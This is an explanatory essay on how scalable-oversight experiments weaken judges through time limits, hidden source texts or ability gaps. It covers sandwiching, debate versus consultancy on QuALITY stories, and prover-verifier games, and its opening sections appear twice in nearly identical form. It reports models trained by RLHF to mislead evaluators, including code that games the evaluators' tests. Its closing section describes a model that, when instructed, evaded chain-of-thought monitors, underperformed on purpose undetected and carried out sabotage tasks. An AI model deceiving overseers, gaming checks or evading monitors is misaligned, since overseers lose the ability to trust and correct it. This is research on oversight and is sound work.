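# Time limits and hidden source texts as ways to simulate a weak overseer

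## How experimenters make a judge weaker than the system being judged

Scalable oversight is the branch of AI safety research on supervising AI systems whose work the supervisor cannot reliably judge unaided. Developers train language models partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare or rate a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the kind of answer they rated well. This depends on raters who can tell a good answer from a bad one. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) points out that when raters cannot do this, RLHF teaches a model to sound truthful whether or not it is.

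Researchers have proposed several methods for supervising a system more capable than its overseer, but these methods are hard to test. The judge, the person or weaker model who must decide which answer is right, has to be unable to find the answer alone, because otherwise the method isn't needed. The experimenter has to know the answer in order to check the judge's decision. If a system outperforms every human at some task, there may be no experimenter who knows the answer.

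Experimenters commonly create the capability gap artificially. They take questions with known answers and either limit how long the judge may read a text or withhold the text altogether. They can also choose a less skilled judge. Each choice makes the judge fail for a different reason, and it is not obvious which failure most resembles that of a human overseeing a superhuman system.

### Sandwiching

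The general design behind these experiments comes from *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (Cotra, 2021). Cotra's starting example was GPT-3, a language model that had absorbed a lot of medical text and could perhaps have given better health advice than strangers on the internet, but tended to imitate them instead. Cotra asked how people who know less medicine than the model could get its best advice, and how they could tell that they had succeeded.

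Cotra proposed "sandwiching" the model between two groups of people, one less capable than the model at the task and one more capable. The less capable group tries to get the model to perform as well as it would under the more capable group's supervision. For instance, people who cannot program might train a model to write code, or people who speak only English might train one to translate into French. Software engineers or fluent bilinguals then provide the standard of comparison.

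*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) turns this into a procedure with two loops. In the inner loop, non-experts work with the model until they are convinced that it performs the task well. They may not consult the experts or anything the experts have written, and the experts only grade the result at the end. In the outer loop, the researchers revise the oversight technique and repeat the process. They hope to find a technique that works on the first attempt without grading, because no expert will be available to grade the result in the real situations the experiment simulates. Keeping the experts out of the inner loop is therefore essential. In a reply to a comment on *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, Cotra endorsed the strict version of this rule, under which no data from the experts should enter the training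 at all.

For their own trial, Bowman and colleagues relaxed the design in two ways. Participants could talk to a fixed model but not retrain it, and the answer key of a multiple-choice test replaced the experts. Using an answer key, which is also standard in the debate experiments, makes a study much cheaper but limits it to questions that have one.

Experimenters need to measure whether the non-experts are weak enough. Bowman and colleagues assigned five people to each of two tasks and excluded one person from each task's results. On exam questions, the excluded person had scored 84% without help, compared with 57% for the other four. On reading questions with a time limit, the figures were 89% and 49%. Both excluded participants had also beaten the model's best result, so they were not weaker than the system they were meant to judge.

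Sandwiching is also limited because it requires someone more capable than the model. Cotra guesses, with considerable uncertainty, that techniques that work across many domains and levels of overseer skill will probably keep working when models become slightly better than the best humans. That seems reasonable to me if the models are only slightly better, but a sandwiching experiment cannot confirm it.

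## How experimenters make a judge weaker than the system being judged

Scalable oversight is the branch of AI safety research on supervising AI systems whose work the supervisor cannot reliably judge unaided. Developers train language models partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare or rate a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the kind of answer they rated well. This depends on raters who can tell a good answer from a bad one. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that when raters cannot do this, the same training teaches a model to sound truthful, whether or not it is.

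Researchers have proposed several methods for supervising a system more capable than its overseer, but these methods are hard to test. The judge, meaning the person or weaker model who must decide which answer is right, has to be unable to find the answer alone, or the test can't show whether the method helped. The experimenter also has to know the answer in order to check the judge's decision. If the system outperforms every human at a task, there may be no experimenter who knows the right answer.

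Experimenters usually create the capability gap artificially. They take questions with known answers and weaken the judge, either by limiting how long the judge may read a text or by withholding the text. They can also choose a less skilled judge. Each method makes the judge fail for a different reason, and it is not obvious which failure most resembles that of a human overseeing a superhuman system.

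### Sandwiching

The general design behind these experiments comes from *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (Cotra, 2021). Cotra's starting example was GPT-3, a language model trained on a great deal of medical text. It could perhaps have given better health advice than strangers on the internet, but it tended to imitate them instead. Cotra asked how people who know less medicine than the model could get its best advice and tell that they had succeeded.

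Cotra proposed "sandwiching" the model between two groups of people, one less capable than the model at the task and one more capable. The less capable group tries to get the model to do as well as it would have done under the more capable group's supervision. For instance, people who cannot program might train a model to write code, or people who know almost no French might train one to translate into French. Software engineers or fluent bilinguals would then provide the standard of comparison.

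Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, turned this into a procedure with two loops. In the inner loop, the non-experts work with the model until they believe it performs the task well. They may not consult the experts or anything the experts have written. The experts only grade the result at the end. In the outer loop, the researchers revise the oversight technique and repeat the process. They hope to find a technique that works on the first attempt without grading, because no expert will be available to grade the result when the technique is needed for real. The experts must therefore stay out of the inner loop. Cotra, replying to a comment on *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, endorsed a strict version of this rule, under which no data from the experts should enter the training at all.

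In their own trial, Bowman and colleagues relaxed the design in two ways. Participants could talk to a fixed model but not retrain it, and the answer key of a multiple-choice test replaced the experts. Using an answer key, as the debate experiments also do, makes a study much cheaper but limits it to questions that have one.

Experimenters need to measure whether the non-experts are weak enough. Bowman and colleagues assigned five people to each of two tasks and excluded one person from the results of each. On exam questions, the excluded person had scored 84% without help, compared with 57% for the other four. On reading questions with a time limit, the figures were 89% and 49%. Both excluded people had also beaten the model's best result, so neither could serve as a weaker judge.

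Sandwiching is also limited because it needs people more capable than the model. Cotra guesses, with considerable uncertainty, that techniques that work across many domains and for overseers at many skill levels will probably keep working when models slightly surpass the best humans. This is plausible for a small step, but no sandwiching experiment can confirm it.

### Debate and consultancy

Most of these experiments test debate, an oversight method that Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018. Two equally capable parties who know the material argue for opposing answers, and a judge who does not know it picks one. Each debater has a reason to expose the other's false claims, so the method should favour the truth as long as lying is harder than refuting a lie.

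In the version that Michael and colleagues ran, the debaters write their opening statements without seeing each other's and then take turns. After every round the judge gives a probability for each answer, and either stops or asks for another round. The judge's score is

log₂(p) − 0.05t

where p is the final probability on the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who stops at once, undecided between two answers, scores −1. A judge who is certain and right scores 0, less the charge for any extra rounds. A well-calibrated judge who goes from 80% to 90% confidence gains about 0.25 in expected score, which pays for five more rounds.

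In consultancy, the judge hears from only one informed party, the consultant, who is equally likely to argue for the right answer or the wrong one. The judge can ask questions, as in a debate, but nobody contradicts the replies. Michael and colleagues double the consultant's word limit so that each round contains as much argument and quotation as a round of debate.

Consultancy is the usual comparison for debate because it gives the judge expert information without an opponent. If judges do better in debates than in consultancies, the likely cause is the opponent. A comparison with judges who get no help would not separate the benefit of an opponent from the benefit of hearing from anyone informed. Michael and colleagues also intend consultancy as a worst case of RLHF, in which one person evaluates one expert system that may be misleading them. The consultant defends the correct answer only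 half the time, which is harsher than ordinary RLHF, where a model may be right much more often, but it means the judge can't infer the correct answer from which one the consultant defends.

### The QuALITY questions

Most of these experiments draw their questions from *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), a reading test with 6,737 multiple-choice questions on 381 English texts. About three-quarters of the texts are stories, mostly science fiction, from Project Gutenberg, a library of public-domain books. A typical story has about 5,000 words, which Bowman and colleagues estimate takes 15 to 30 minutes to read.

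The question writers were 22 freelancers, most with degrees or professional experience in literature or teaching. Each read a whole text, wrote ten four-option questions about it, and earned a bonus for questions that readers with little time got wrong. Pang and colleagues tested each question on five people who had 40 seconds to skim the text or search it for a word, then 5 seconds to answer. Three or five other people answered after reading the whole text with no time limit. A question stayed in the set only if a majority agreed on one answer and a majority found the question answerable and unambiguous. The hard subset contains the 3,360 questions, almost exactly half, that most of the time-limited readers got wrong.

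A careful reader can answer most of the hard questions correctly. Pang and colleagues gave each question in a sample to three new readers with no time limit, and the majority answer matched the official one on 89.1% of the hard questions and 97.0% of the easy ones.

Hard questions do not always require the whole story, though. The untimed readers rated only 26.1% of hard questions as needing a third of the text or more, against 21.7% of easy ones. *L-Eval* (2023), a benchmark for language models that read long inputs, re-examined 202 QuALITY questions on 20 stories and found that most can be answered by extracting the right paragraphs. If one paragraph answers a question, a hurried judge only has to find it, and a judge who cannot see the story only needs somebody to quote it. Michael and colleagues therefore dropped questions that the untimed readers had marked as needing just a sentence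 or two of context.

### Timed judges and hidden-text judges

Cotra's examples of sandwiching all involve people who lack a skill. Another comment on *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* suggested it would be easier to take people who could do the task and either give them too little time or withhold some relevant facts. The QuALITY experiments use both methods.

*Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) includes a question about what clearly showed the humility of Si Pond, a space pilot. The correct option is that he did not realise he would count as a celebrity in the Kudos Room, a bar he had dreamed of visiting. The wrong option is his quaint behaviour at a banquet where he received a gold watch. The side arguing for the correct answer can quote Si's confusion when a woman at the bar notices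 his space pin, while the other side can quote a line saying that he would have preferred a more tangible reward than the watch.

A timed judge may see the whole source text, but only for a set number of seconds or minutes. Parrish and colleagues allowed 90 seconds, with the arguments and quotes beside the passage, and Bowman and colleagues allowed five minutes. Information theory has a convenient way to describe this judge's position. It writes the uncertainty about an answer, given some evidence, as H(answer | evidence), and measures it in bits: one bit for two equally likely options, and zero when the evidence settles the matter. For a timed judge

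H(answer | text) = 0

because the story in front of the judge determines which option is right. What the judge lacks is the time to work it out. (The zero holds in principle. Careful readers still depart from the official answer on about one hard question in nine, so some real ambiguity probably remains.)

A hidden-text judge never sees the story, only arguments about it and quotes from it. Before the arguments began, the judges in Michael and colleagues' study gave each answer a probability between 45% and 55% in 91% of debates, which corresponds to at least 0.99 bits of uncertainty out of a possible 1. More time to think would not bring a judge closer to the correct answer, because only new evidence can help. Fiction works well for this purpose because general knowledge is almost useless for answering questions about an invented story. The method is less reliable when the judge is a model,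 since a public-domain story may well have been in its training data.

The judge sees evidence mainly as certified quotes, excerpts that the experimental system guarantees to be verbatim. In Michael and colleagues' debates, each side can quote up to 250 characters per turn, so a round reveals at most about 1.8% of an average story. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, a research note on debates with language models as both debaters and judges, describes an automatic version in which a program compares each quote with the passage and labels it verified or unverified. The judge is told to trust only verified quotes. Certification stops a debater from inventing evidence, but not from choosing it selectively.

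Arguments give a timed judge no information about the answer that isn't already in the text, but they can save work by pointing to the right page or waste time by pointing to the wrong one. A hidden-text judge can learn what happened in the story only from arguments and quotes. A timed judge who doubts a quote can read the lines around it (in Parrish and colleagues' interface, clicking on the quote scrolled the passage to the right place), whereas a hidden-text judge has to ask the debaters or hope that the opponent objects.

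In practice the two restrictions overlap. A judge given five minutes can read between a sixth and a third of a typical story at normal speed, and knows no more about the rest than a hidden-text judge would, except that the timed judge chose which part to skip. Michael and colleagues' scoring also puts some time pressure on a judge who cannot see the text, because it penalizes extra rounds. They added the penalty because debaters with unlimited rounds could eventually quote the entire story, giving the judge the same access to the text that they had. Still, the choice of restriction may affect the results, since arguments did not help Parrish and colleagues' timed judges, while debate did help Michael and colleagues' hidden-text judges.

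### Ability gaps

The remaining option is to use a judge with less skill or expertise, as Cotra originally had in mind. This requires no time limit or hidden text. Bowman and colleagues did this with MMLU, a set of practice exam questions ranging from school to professional level, many of which require knowledge that most people lack. The judge can also be a weaker language model that evaluates arguments from a stronger one.

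An ability gap can involve computation, knowledge, or both. A mathematics problem determines its own answer, as a QuALITY story does, so a judge who cannot solve it has the necessary information but cannot work out the answer. A question about a point of law may depend on a rule the judge has never met, and then more thought does not help, just as it did not help the judge who had never read about Si Pond. Real expertise usually combines computation and knowledge, which makes an ability gap more realistic but also makes it harder to say why a judge failed.

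Supporters of time limits argue that the overseer of a superhuman system will often have the relevant material but be unable to work through it, as a timed judge is. Supporters of hiding the text argue that such a system will know things its overseer does not, so a judge must lack evidence to represent that overseer. A third view, which *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* shares, is that a real difference in ability is closer to the situation people will eventually face, even if hidden texts are easier to start with.

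## The case for limiting the judge's time

People who oversee AI systems can usually see the program, proof or log they have to check. But they don't have time to look everywhere for errors, and the shortage gets worse as systems write faster than people read. If that is the main difficulty of oversight, an experiment should give the judge everything needed to find the answer but too little time to go through it all.

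Suppose a system produces N pieces of work a month and its overseers have B hours between them. The average time they can give each piece is

h = B / N

Overseers with B hours to check N pieces of work have an average of h = B/N hours for each. If a thorough check takes c hours, they have time for only a fraction h/c of one. A reader given five minutes for a QuALITY story that takes 15 to 30 minutes to read thoroughly is in the same position, with h/c between one-sixth and one-third. Overseers can spend longer on the pieces that worry them, but that leaves less time for the others. When N grows faster than B, the fraction shrinks, even if the overseers are as skilled as before and nothing is hidden from them.

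A timed judge can also check a claim against the source, as a real overseer can. And the true answer is cheap to get, because the same sort of people can supply it if the experimenters remove the clock. There is no need to find doctors or mathematicians. (Experiments that hide the text share this advantage, so it favours time limits only over experiments that need real experts.)

### Reviewers are already short of time

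In software teams, a pull request is a proposed change to shared code that colleagues normally review before it is merged. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer. By April 2026 the company was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but had only 1.5 times as many reviewers. The median pull request had also grown from 35 lines to 61. If each reviewer spent the same number of hours as before, the time available fell to about half its earlier level per pull request, and to little more than a quarter per line.

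Reviewers mostly coped by doing less with each change. The share of pull requests that got any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, but silently approved roughly twice as many as before. The share that got an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. Part of the decline in human review was due to policy, because late in the period the company began approving some changes automatically. The reviewers could read all of the code and worked with it every day, so a lack of evidence or skill is unlikely to explain the rest.

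It is less clear that this did any harm. He and colleagues found no rise in the share of changes that developers later reversed, and no unusual number of bug fixes in the two weeks after an AI-written change. They warn that these measures miss many defects. The company was unusually enthusiastic about AI and did not limit spending on coding tools, so the shortage is probably milder at most firms.

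In a more extreme case from mathematics, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model on 6 October 2026, grouped into 372 families of related results. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, and the average result took about as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the premium version of its chatbot. Experts typically need months or years to review a major result.

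Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that the next day OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. The sign error is a strong example for supporters of time limits, because plenty of mathematicians could presumably have spotted it, but someone first had to reach the faulty line among hundreds of papers.

Computers can do some of this checking. By Techno-Science's count, about 42% of the main results had a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify each step of a proof. People still have to decide whether each result is new and important, and they have to check the proofs of results that have no Lean version.

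Developers may also respond to the shortage by using fewer human graders. In June 2025 the mathematician Terence Tao said of long proofs produced during training, "You can't hire enough humans to grade those". The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer* pairs this remark with OpenAI's announcement, soon afterwards, of a model that had reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad problems, apparently without expert feedback at every step. Kostakos (2026), in *Ignore the Writing*, expects AI systems to end up both writing and reviewing academic papers. If so, people will check a smaller share of the work, and the time they spend on that share will matter more.

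### What timed people could and could not check

Bowman and colleagues tested whether a chatbot could make up for a lack of time. Four people answered multiple-choice questions about QuALITY stories, with five minutes for each question. They answered 100 questions with help from a model that had the story in front of it, then another 100 alone. They got 48.6% right alone (guessing would give 25%), and the model alone scored 66.9% at best. With the model's help, they got 76.8% right, and a vote combining the four people's answers, weighted by confidence, got 86.0%. The published accuracy for readers without a time limit is 93.5%.

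The participants' notes suggest why the help worked. One participant's most reliable method was to ask the model for a quote containing the answer and then check the quote against the story. Even when the model only paraphrased, it often mentioned a distinctive term, such as "radium gun", that a participant could search for. Participants trusted the model less on questions of interpretation, where it tended to invent things or make too much of weak evidence.

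The time limit also restricted how people could use the model. On the exam questions, which had no time limit, participants often restarted the conversation and asked about each option separately to see whether the model contradicted itself. They restarted an average of 2.0 times per conversation on those questions, but only 0.1 times when they had five minutes. Reading any help takes a real overseer time too, and this may be one reason why arguments did not help Parrish and colleagues' judges, who had only 90 seconds.

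The sample of four people was very small, and they saw the correct answer after each question, which no overseer of a superhuman system would. The model was also meant to be useful. Two years later, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studied models trained to win approval.

Wen and colleagues gave 35 experienced readers three minutes to choose between two answers to a QuALITY question. Each reader had the story and a model's argument for one of the answers. A separate group of ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a model's program solved a problem from APPS, a set of programming exercises. The students could run the program and write their own tests. For each task, Wen and colleagues sampled 250 questions and compared a model's outputs before and after RLHF, without telling the evaluators which was which. They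 took the correct answers from QuALITY's untimed readers and checked the programs against an average of 34 tests per problem, which people had written without a time limit.

| Task | What training rewarded | Judgments that were wrong, before and after | Wrong outputs that people accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Predicted ratings of similar arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
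| Reading | Predicted preferences of chatbot users | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | Passing the two simplest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models hardly became more accurate, but people approved their outputs 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points more often. In the first row, evaluators choosing between two answers were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance. They were making an effort, since readers used the full three minutes both before and after the training, and the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

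The programming result shows how evaluators' lack of time can affect what a model learns. In a pilot, evaluators had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two simplest official tests. The trained model then wrote incorrect programs that passed the evaluators' own tests. Its code was also more tangled, which made people rely on tests even more. One such program passed every test the evaluators tried but only 26.8% of the official tests, compared with 58.3% for the untrained model's attempt.

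The reading results support the time-limit view less directly. For the first row, the model learned to persuade from the ratings of people who had no time limit, and it then persuaded readers who had one. Wen and colleagues also never varied the limit, so their data can't show how much of the damage another half-hour would have undone.

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, used a much shorter limit because their task was much easier. They gave people 45 seconds to judge whether a solution to a grade-school maths problem was correct. They recruited 75 people, excluded four whose judgments were statistically no better than chance, and collected 15,983 judgments. Without the time limit, most adults could presumably check any of these solutions, so they would judge clear and muddled ones about equally accurately. The limit makes their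 accuracy depend on how clear the solution is.

When Kirchner and colleagues trained a model only to reach the right final answer, it solved more problems, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible. People judging them became slower and less accurate. (The human accuracy figures appear only as charts, so the directions are clearer than the sizes.)

Their remedy was a game between two models. A large one, the prover, writes solutions. In its helpful role it earns a reward for solutions that are right and convincing, and in its sneaky role for solutions that are wrong and convincing. A small one, the verifier, learns to tell right from wrong, and the two train in alternating rounds. For a problem x and a solution z, let c(x, z) be 1 if the solution is right and v(x, z) be 1 if the verifier accepts it, and let both be 0 otherwise. The ideal outcome has two properties:

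- Completeness: for every problem x, the helpful prover's solution z has c(x, z) = v(x, z) = 1.
- Soundness: for every solution z from any prover of the same kind, if c(x, z) = 0 then v(x, z) = 0.

The models only approximate this, but over the rounds people judged the helpful solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, those solutions were as easy to check as the starting model's, and more of them were correct. However, the model solved fewer problems than the one trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a legibility tax.

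The verifier in this experiment had about a thousandth of the prover's computing power in training. Solutions written to suit this much weaker model also suited people in a hurry, which is some evidence that time limits and ability gaps cause similar mistakes. With the sneaky solutions, however, people caught fewer of the wrong ones over the rounds, even as the verifier became harder to fool. But the human result comes from a pilot in which ten people had a minute per solution and judged the rounds in order over a month, so fatigue could have caused the decline.

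Kirchner and colleagues suspected that the legibility tax could be avoided by having one model solve the problem and another rewrite the solution for readers. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) describes such a system, in which a translator model made solutions easier to follow without reducing accuracy. The paper leaves tests with human readers for future work, so it does not show that a person with 45 seconds would judge the translations more accurately.

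### Whether a slow expert can stand for a weak mind

The main objection to time limits is that people in these experiments are short of time but otherwise capable. Without help, the combined vote of Bowman and colleagues' readers was right 50.0% of the time after five minutes, while untimed readers get 93.5%. Someone overseeing a superhuman system might also be right half the time after five minutes, and still be right only half the time after five years. An experiment that stops at five minutes wouldn't reveal the difference between these two judges. An oversight method that points to the right paragraph, for instance, could easily work for the first judge and fail for the second, because it only helps a judge who will understand the paragraph.

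Bowman and colleagues' participants were a mild version of the second judge. They had no time limit on the exam questions and still got only 57.2% right without help, presumably because many questions required facts they did not know and were not allowed to look up.

Supporters of time limits can answer that no overseer has unlimited time either, so the relevant value is A(T) at the largest T that people can manage in practice. If a team would need ten thousand years to check a system's work, it doesn't help that they would eventually succeed. However much time they are given, human overseers are like the verifiers in complexity theory, which can take only a limited number of steps. A five-minute limit on a half-hour story is then a small-scale version of a one-year limit on a proof that would take a thousand years to read.

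I think this reply is largely right, since much of a very capable system's advantage may be that it does more work in an hour than its overseers can. However, the simulated gap is small. Bowman and colleagues' readers had time for at least a sixth of a typical story, and a method that helps someone skip five-sixths of a text may not help someone who has to skip 99.9% of it. Experimenters could at least try shorter time limits or longer texts.

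The reply fails when the judge lacks the concepts needed to understand the decisive step. A QuALITY reader can understand the right paragraph once they reach it, but a non-expert judging research mathematics may lack those concepts. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), which covers a model's attempts at ten research-level problems, says that correctness is hard to establish without expert review. Hiring more non-experts, or giving them more time, would not replace that review.

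Experts can get stuck as well. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior mathematician who tried to read one of the 722 manuscripts, which was on a favourite problem of his. He found it so unintelligible that he would have rejected it as a journal editor. The problem may just be bad writing, in which case more hours or a good translator model would help. If the ideas were beyond him, it is less clear that either would help.

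A lack of expertise can be seen as a lack of time when the missing concepts are ones that people have already learned and can teach, since a non-expert can become an expert in ten years. But we can learn very little about ten years of study from a five-minute limit on readers who understand every sentence, and people might not be able to learn every concept a superhuman system might use.

Kirchner and colleagues may have seen a small example of this. When they used a verifier with only a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power, training became unstable and the prover's solutions degenerated into repetitive nonsense. They can't rule out poor training settings as the cause, but they also suspect that a verifier that is too weak may be unable to verify the work at all.

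## The case for hiding the source text

A superhuman system will probably know things that its overseers don't know and can't easily look up. Michael and colleagues point out that language models already draw on far more information than any one supervisor has. A doctor could study such a system's advice for a year and still misjudge it if it depends on a result she has never seen. If missing knowledge is the main difficulty of oversight, an experiment shouldn't give the judge a text that contains the answer, however little time the judge has to read it.

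Hiding the source text lets researchers measure how well an oversight method gets evidence out of the system, while an experiment with a time limit measures how well the method helps people use evidence they already have.

Hiding the text also makes the judge depend on the system. A judge with a time limit can skim the story and ignore the arguments, and Michael and colleagues suspect that Parrish and colleagues' judges did this. In their own study, judges had only the arguments to go on, and were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. Michael and colleagues claim that hiding the text "more closely simulates" judging a debate between systems that know much more than the judge, and that this matters for extrapolating the results to highly capable AI.

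Judges also start each new story without knowing its facts. Michael and colleagues let each person judge only one question per story, so that nobody carried facts from one debate into the next. Keeping judges ignorant would be harder in a real subject such as chemistry, where they would learn more with every debate and gradually stop being non-experts.

### The image game

Hiding information from the judge goes back to the original proposal for debate. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) wanted to test their method on systems more capable than people, but most systems at the time were less capable. They therefore replaced "thinks better" with "knows more" by giving the debaters information that the judge could not see and limiting how much of it they could pass on.

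Hidden information began as a substitute for better reasoning. Michael and colleagues make a stronger claim for it, treating the difference in knowledge as part of the real problem. Irving and colleagues offer some support for this view. They expected some questions to depend on material too large to show a person, such as a ten-gigapixel image or the whole internet, and proposed that the debaters reveal small parts of it.

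Their first experiment used MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. Two debating programs saw a digit that was hidden from the judge, an image classifier. One argued for the true digit and the other for a false one. They took turns revealing one inked pixel at a time until they had revealed four or six in total, and the judge then decided which of the two digits the pixels fitted better. Irving and colleagues had trained the judge beforehand on small random sets of pixels and did not train it further during the game. The debaters could use the judge's network while planning and tried 10,000 continuations before each move, so they played close to optimally.

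| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy with random pixels | With debate, if the liar can change the lie | With debate, if the liar must name a digit first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The last column is a demanding test because the liar could choose whichever of the nine false digits worked best, yet the honest player still won most of the time. Once the liar has named a digit, the honest player only needs pixels that rule out that digit, but if the lie can change, the same few pixels have to rule out all nine.

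The successful lies were mostly claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9, and it was easy to pass off a 5 as an 8. Irving and colleagues blame the rule that players could reveal only inked pixels, which stopped the honest player from showing a blank spot where an 8 would have had ink. Quotes from a story have a similar weakness, because proving that a character never lied might take the whole book, even though one sentence can prove that he did.

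Irving and colleagues also built a version for people in which two debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog and each may reveal a single pixel to a human judge. The debaters can talk freely and draw rectangles on a blank copy of the image. If Alice says a small rectangle contains a cat's green eye, Bob might reply that it is a blade of grass behind a dog. Alice can answer that grass would also be green at the top or bottom of the rectangle, and so on until they disagree about one pixel, which she reveals. The researchers found lying in this game extremely difficult, but they played it only informally and report no accuracy figures.

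Both games depend on the rule that a revealed pixel is always genuine. Irving and colleagues remark that nobody can usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if the coin is never revealed. In the experiments with stories, certified quotes serve the same purpose as the revealed pixels.

### From pictures to stories

By 2023, language models could argue well enough for researchers to replace the picture with a story. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* calls its version Hidden Passage QuALITY. Versions of the language model Claude 2 served as both debaters and judge. Each debater wrote one argument without seeing the other's. Training rewarded the debater for how strongly the judge preferred its argument, and the judge learned from the correct answers.

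Over 50 training steps, the judge's accuracy on new questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7%. A "blind" judge, trained on the same questions without any arguments, went from 67.2% to 67.0%. The benefit of seeing the arguments therefore grew from about 6 percentage points to about 11, which is encouraging. But a judge with no information about the passage should get only 50% on two-option questions. Either the model's training data included some of the passages, or the wording of the questions and answers hinted at the correct option. In both cases, the judge had more information than the design intends.

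Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) ran the largest of these early experiments in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. In the main version, GPT-4-Turbo, a language model, played both debaters and the judge, so the judge could not see the story but was otherwise as capable as the debaters. The debaters argued for three rounds, drafting sixteen versions of each argument, and a model that had not seen the story picked the most persuasive one. Khan and colleagues also recruited 30 people as judges and kept 21, based on how well they agreed with each other and explained their decisions. Nobody could judge the same story twice, which limited the human experiments to 200 questions. The final test used 47 of these and collected 953 judgments.

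| Judge | Question and answers only | Consultancy | Debate | Whole story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% | Not tested |

The column for the question and answers alone is the unaided baseline. GPT-4-Turbo scored 48%, about chance, so there is no sign that it remembered the stories. People did a little better than chance, perhaps by noticing which answer sounded more like a story. With debate, they came close to the 89% that Pang and colleagues' readers scored on hard questions when they had the text. However, Khan and colleagues had filtered their questions further and expected informed readers to score above 89%.

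Judges also became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants did. This is probably the best result for supporters of hidden texts, because future systems will presumably be more persuasive than GPT-4-Turbo, and an overseer would want a method that works better with more persuasive systems. Surprisingly, people who could question the debaters between rounds were no more accurate than people who only read a finished transcript, even though asking questions seems like the natural way to get missing information.

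### Why Khan and colleagues hid the text

Khan and colleagues tried other ways of making debate useful before settling on QuALITY. They distinguish three regimes, according to whether the judge has less capability than the debaters, less information, or neither.

| Regime | The judge | What debate has to beat | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability-asymmetric | A weaker model with the same information | The weaker model answering alone | No improvement with Claude 2 judging GPT-4 |
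| Information-asymmetric | An equally capable model without the text | Consultancy | Debate helped |
| Symmetric | The same model with the same information | That model answering alone | GPT-4 did worse with debate on nine of ten sets of questions |

Khan and colleagues attribute the failures with equally capable judges and debaters to the judge being free to ignore the debate. If a model can answer a question well alone, arguments on both sides may only distract it. They then tried GPQA, graduate-level science questions that GPT-4 mostly got wrong, but the debaters didn't know enough to argue well either. Where the debaters were more capable than the judge, they suspect that the judge, Claude 2, was too poor at weighing arguments to benefit from their help. Hiding the text avoided both problems, because the judge had to rely on the debaters and could be the best model available.

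These are good reasons to start with hidden texts, but they are partly about convenience. The QuALITY result shows that debate can work when equally capable parties differ only in what they have read. It is weak evidence that debate works in general, because it came after a search in which debate had failed on other tasks. Those failures are also weak evidence that debate doesn't work in general, since they involved models from 2023 and no training.

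Khan and colleagues also chose their questions partly for convenience. Models trained to be honest often conceded when told to defend a wrong answer to a maths problem or an exam question. They kept arguing when the question was about a long story, because the story usually contained some quote that made the wrong answer look plausible. A real overseer can't count on the dishonest side running out of material, or on its giving up if it does.

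### Reasoning that overseers cannot read

Some overseers already lack information they want. Many language models write out a chain of thought, in which they work through a problem before they answer or act, and developers monitor it for signs of bad intentions. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra in September, reports that Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than that of the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what its chain of thought contains and is less likely to include incriminating information there.

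OpenAI tested this by telling Astra to evade its monitors. Astra could deliberately underperform on evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes evaded the monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hid coded messages in ordinary-looking text. OpenAI also stresses that these tests were mostly adversarial and that Astra behaved better than Sol overall. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra was flagged for serious misbehaviour about half as often as Sol. The tests therefore show what Astra can conceal when told to, but they don't measure how often it conceals anything in ordinary use.

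Extra reading time would not solve this problem. If Astra held back on a test but never wrote that down, a monitor could study its chain of thought for a month and still not find out. The monitor would be in the same position as a judge who cannot see the source text.

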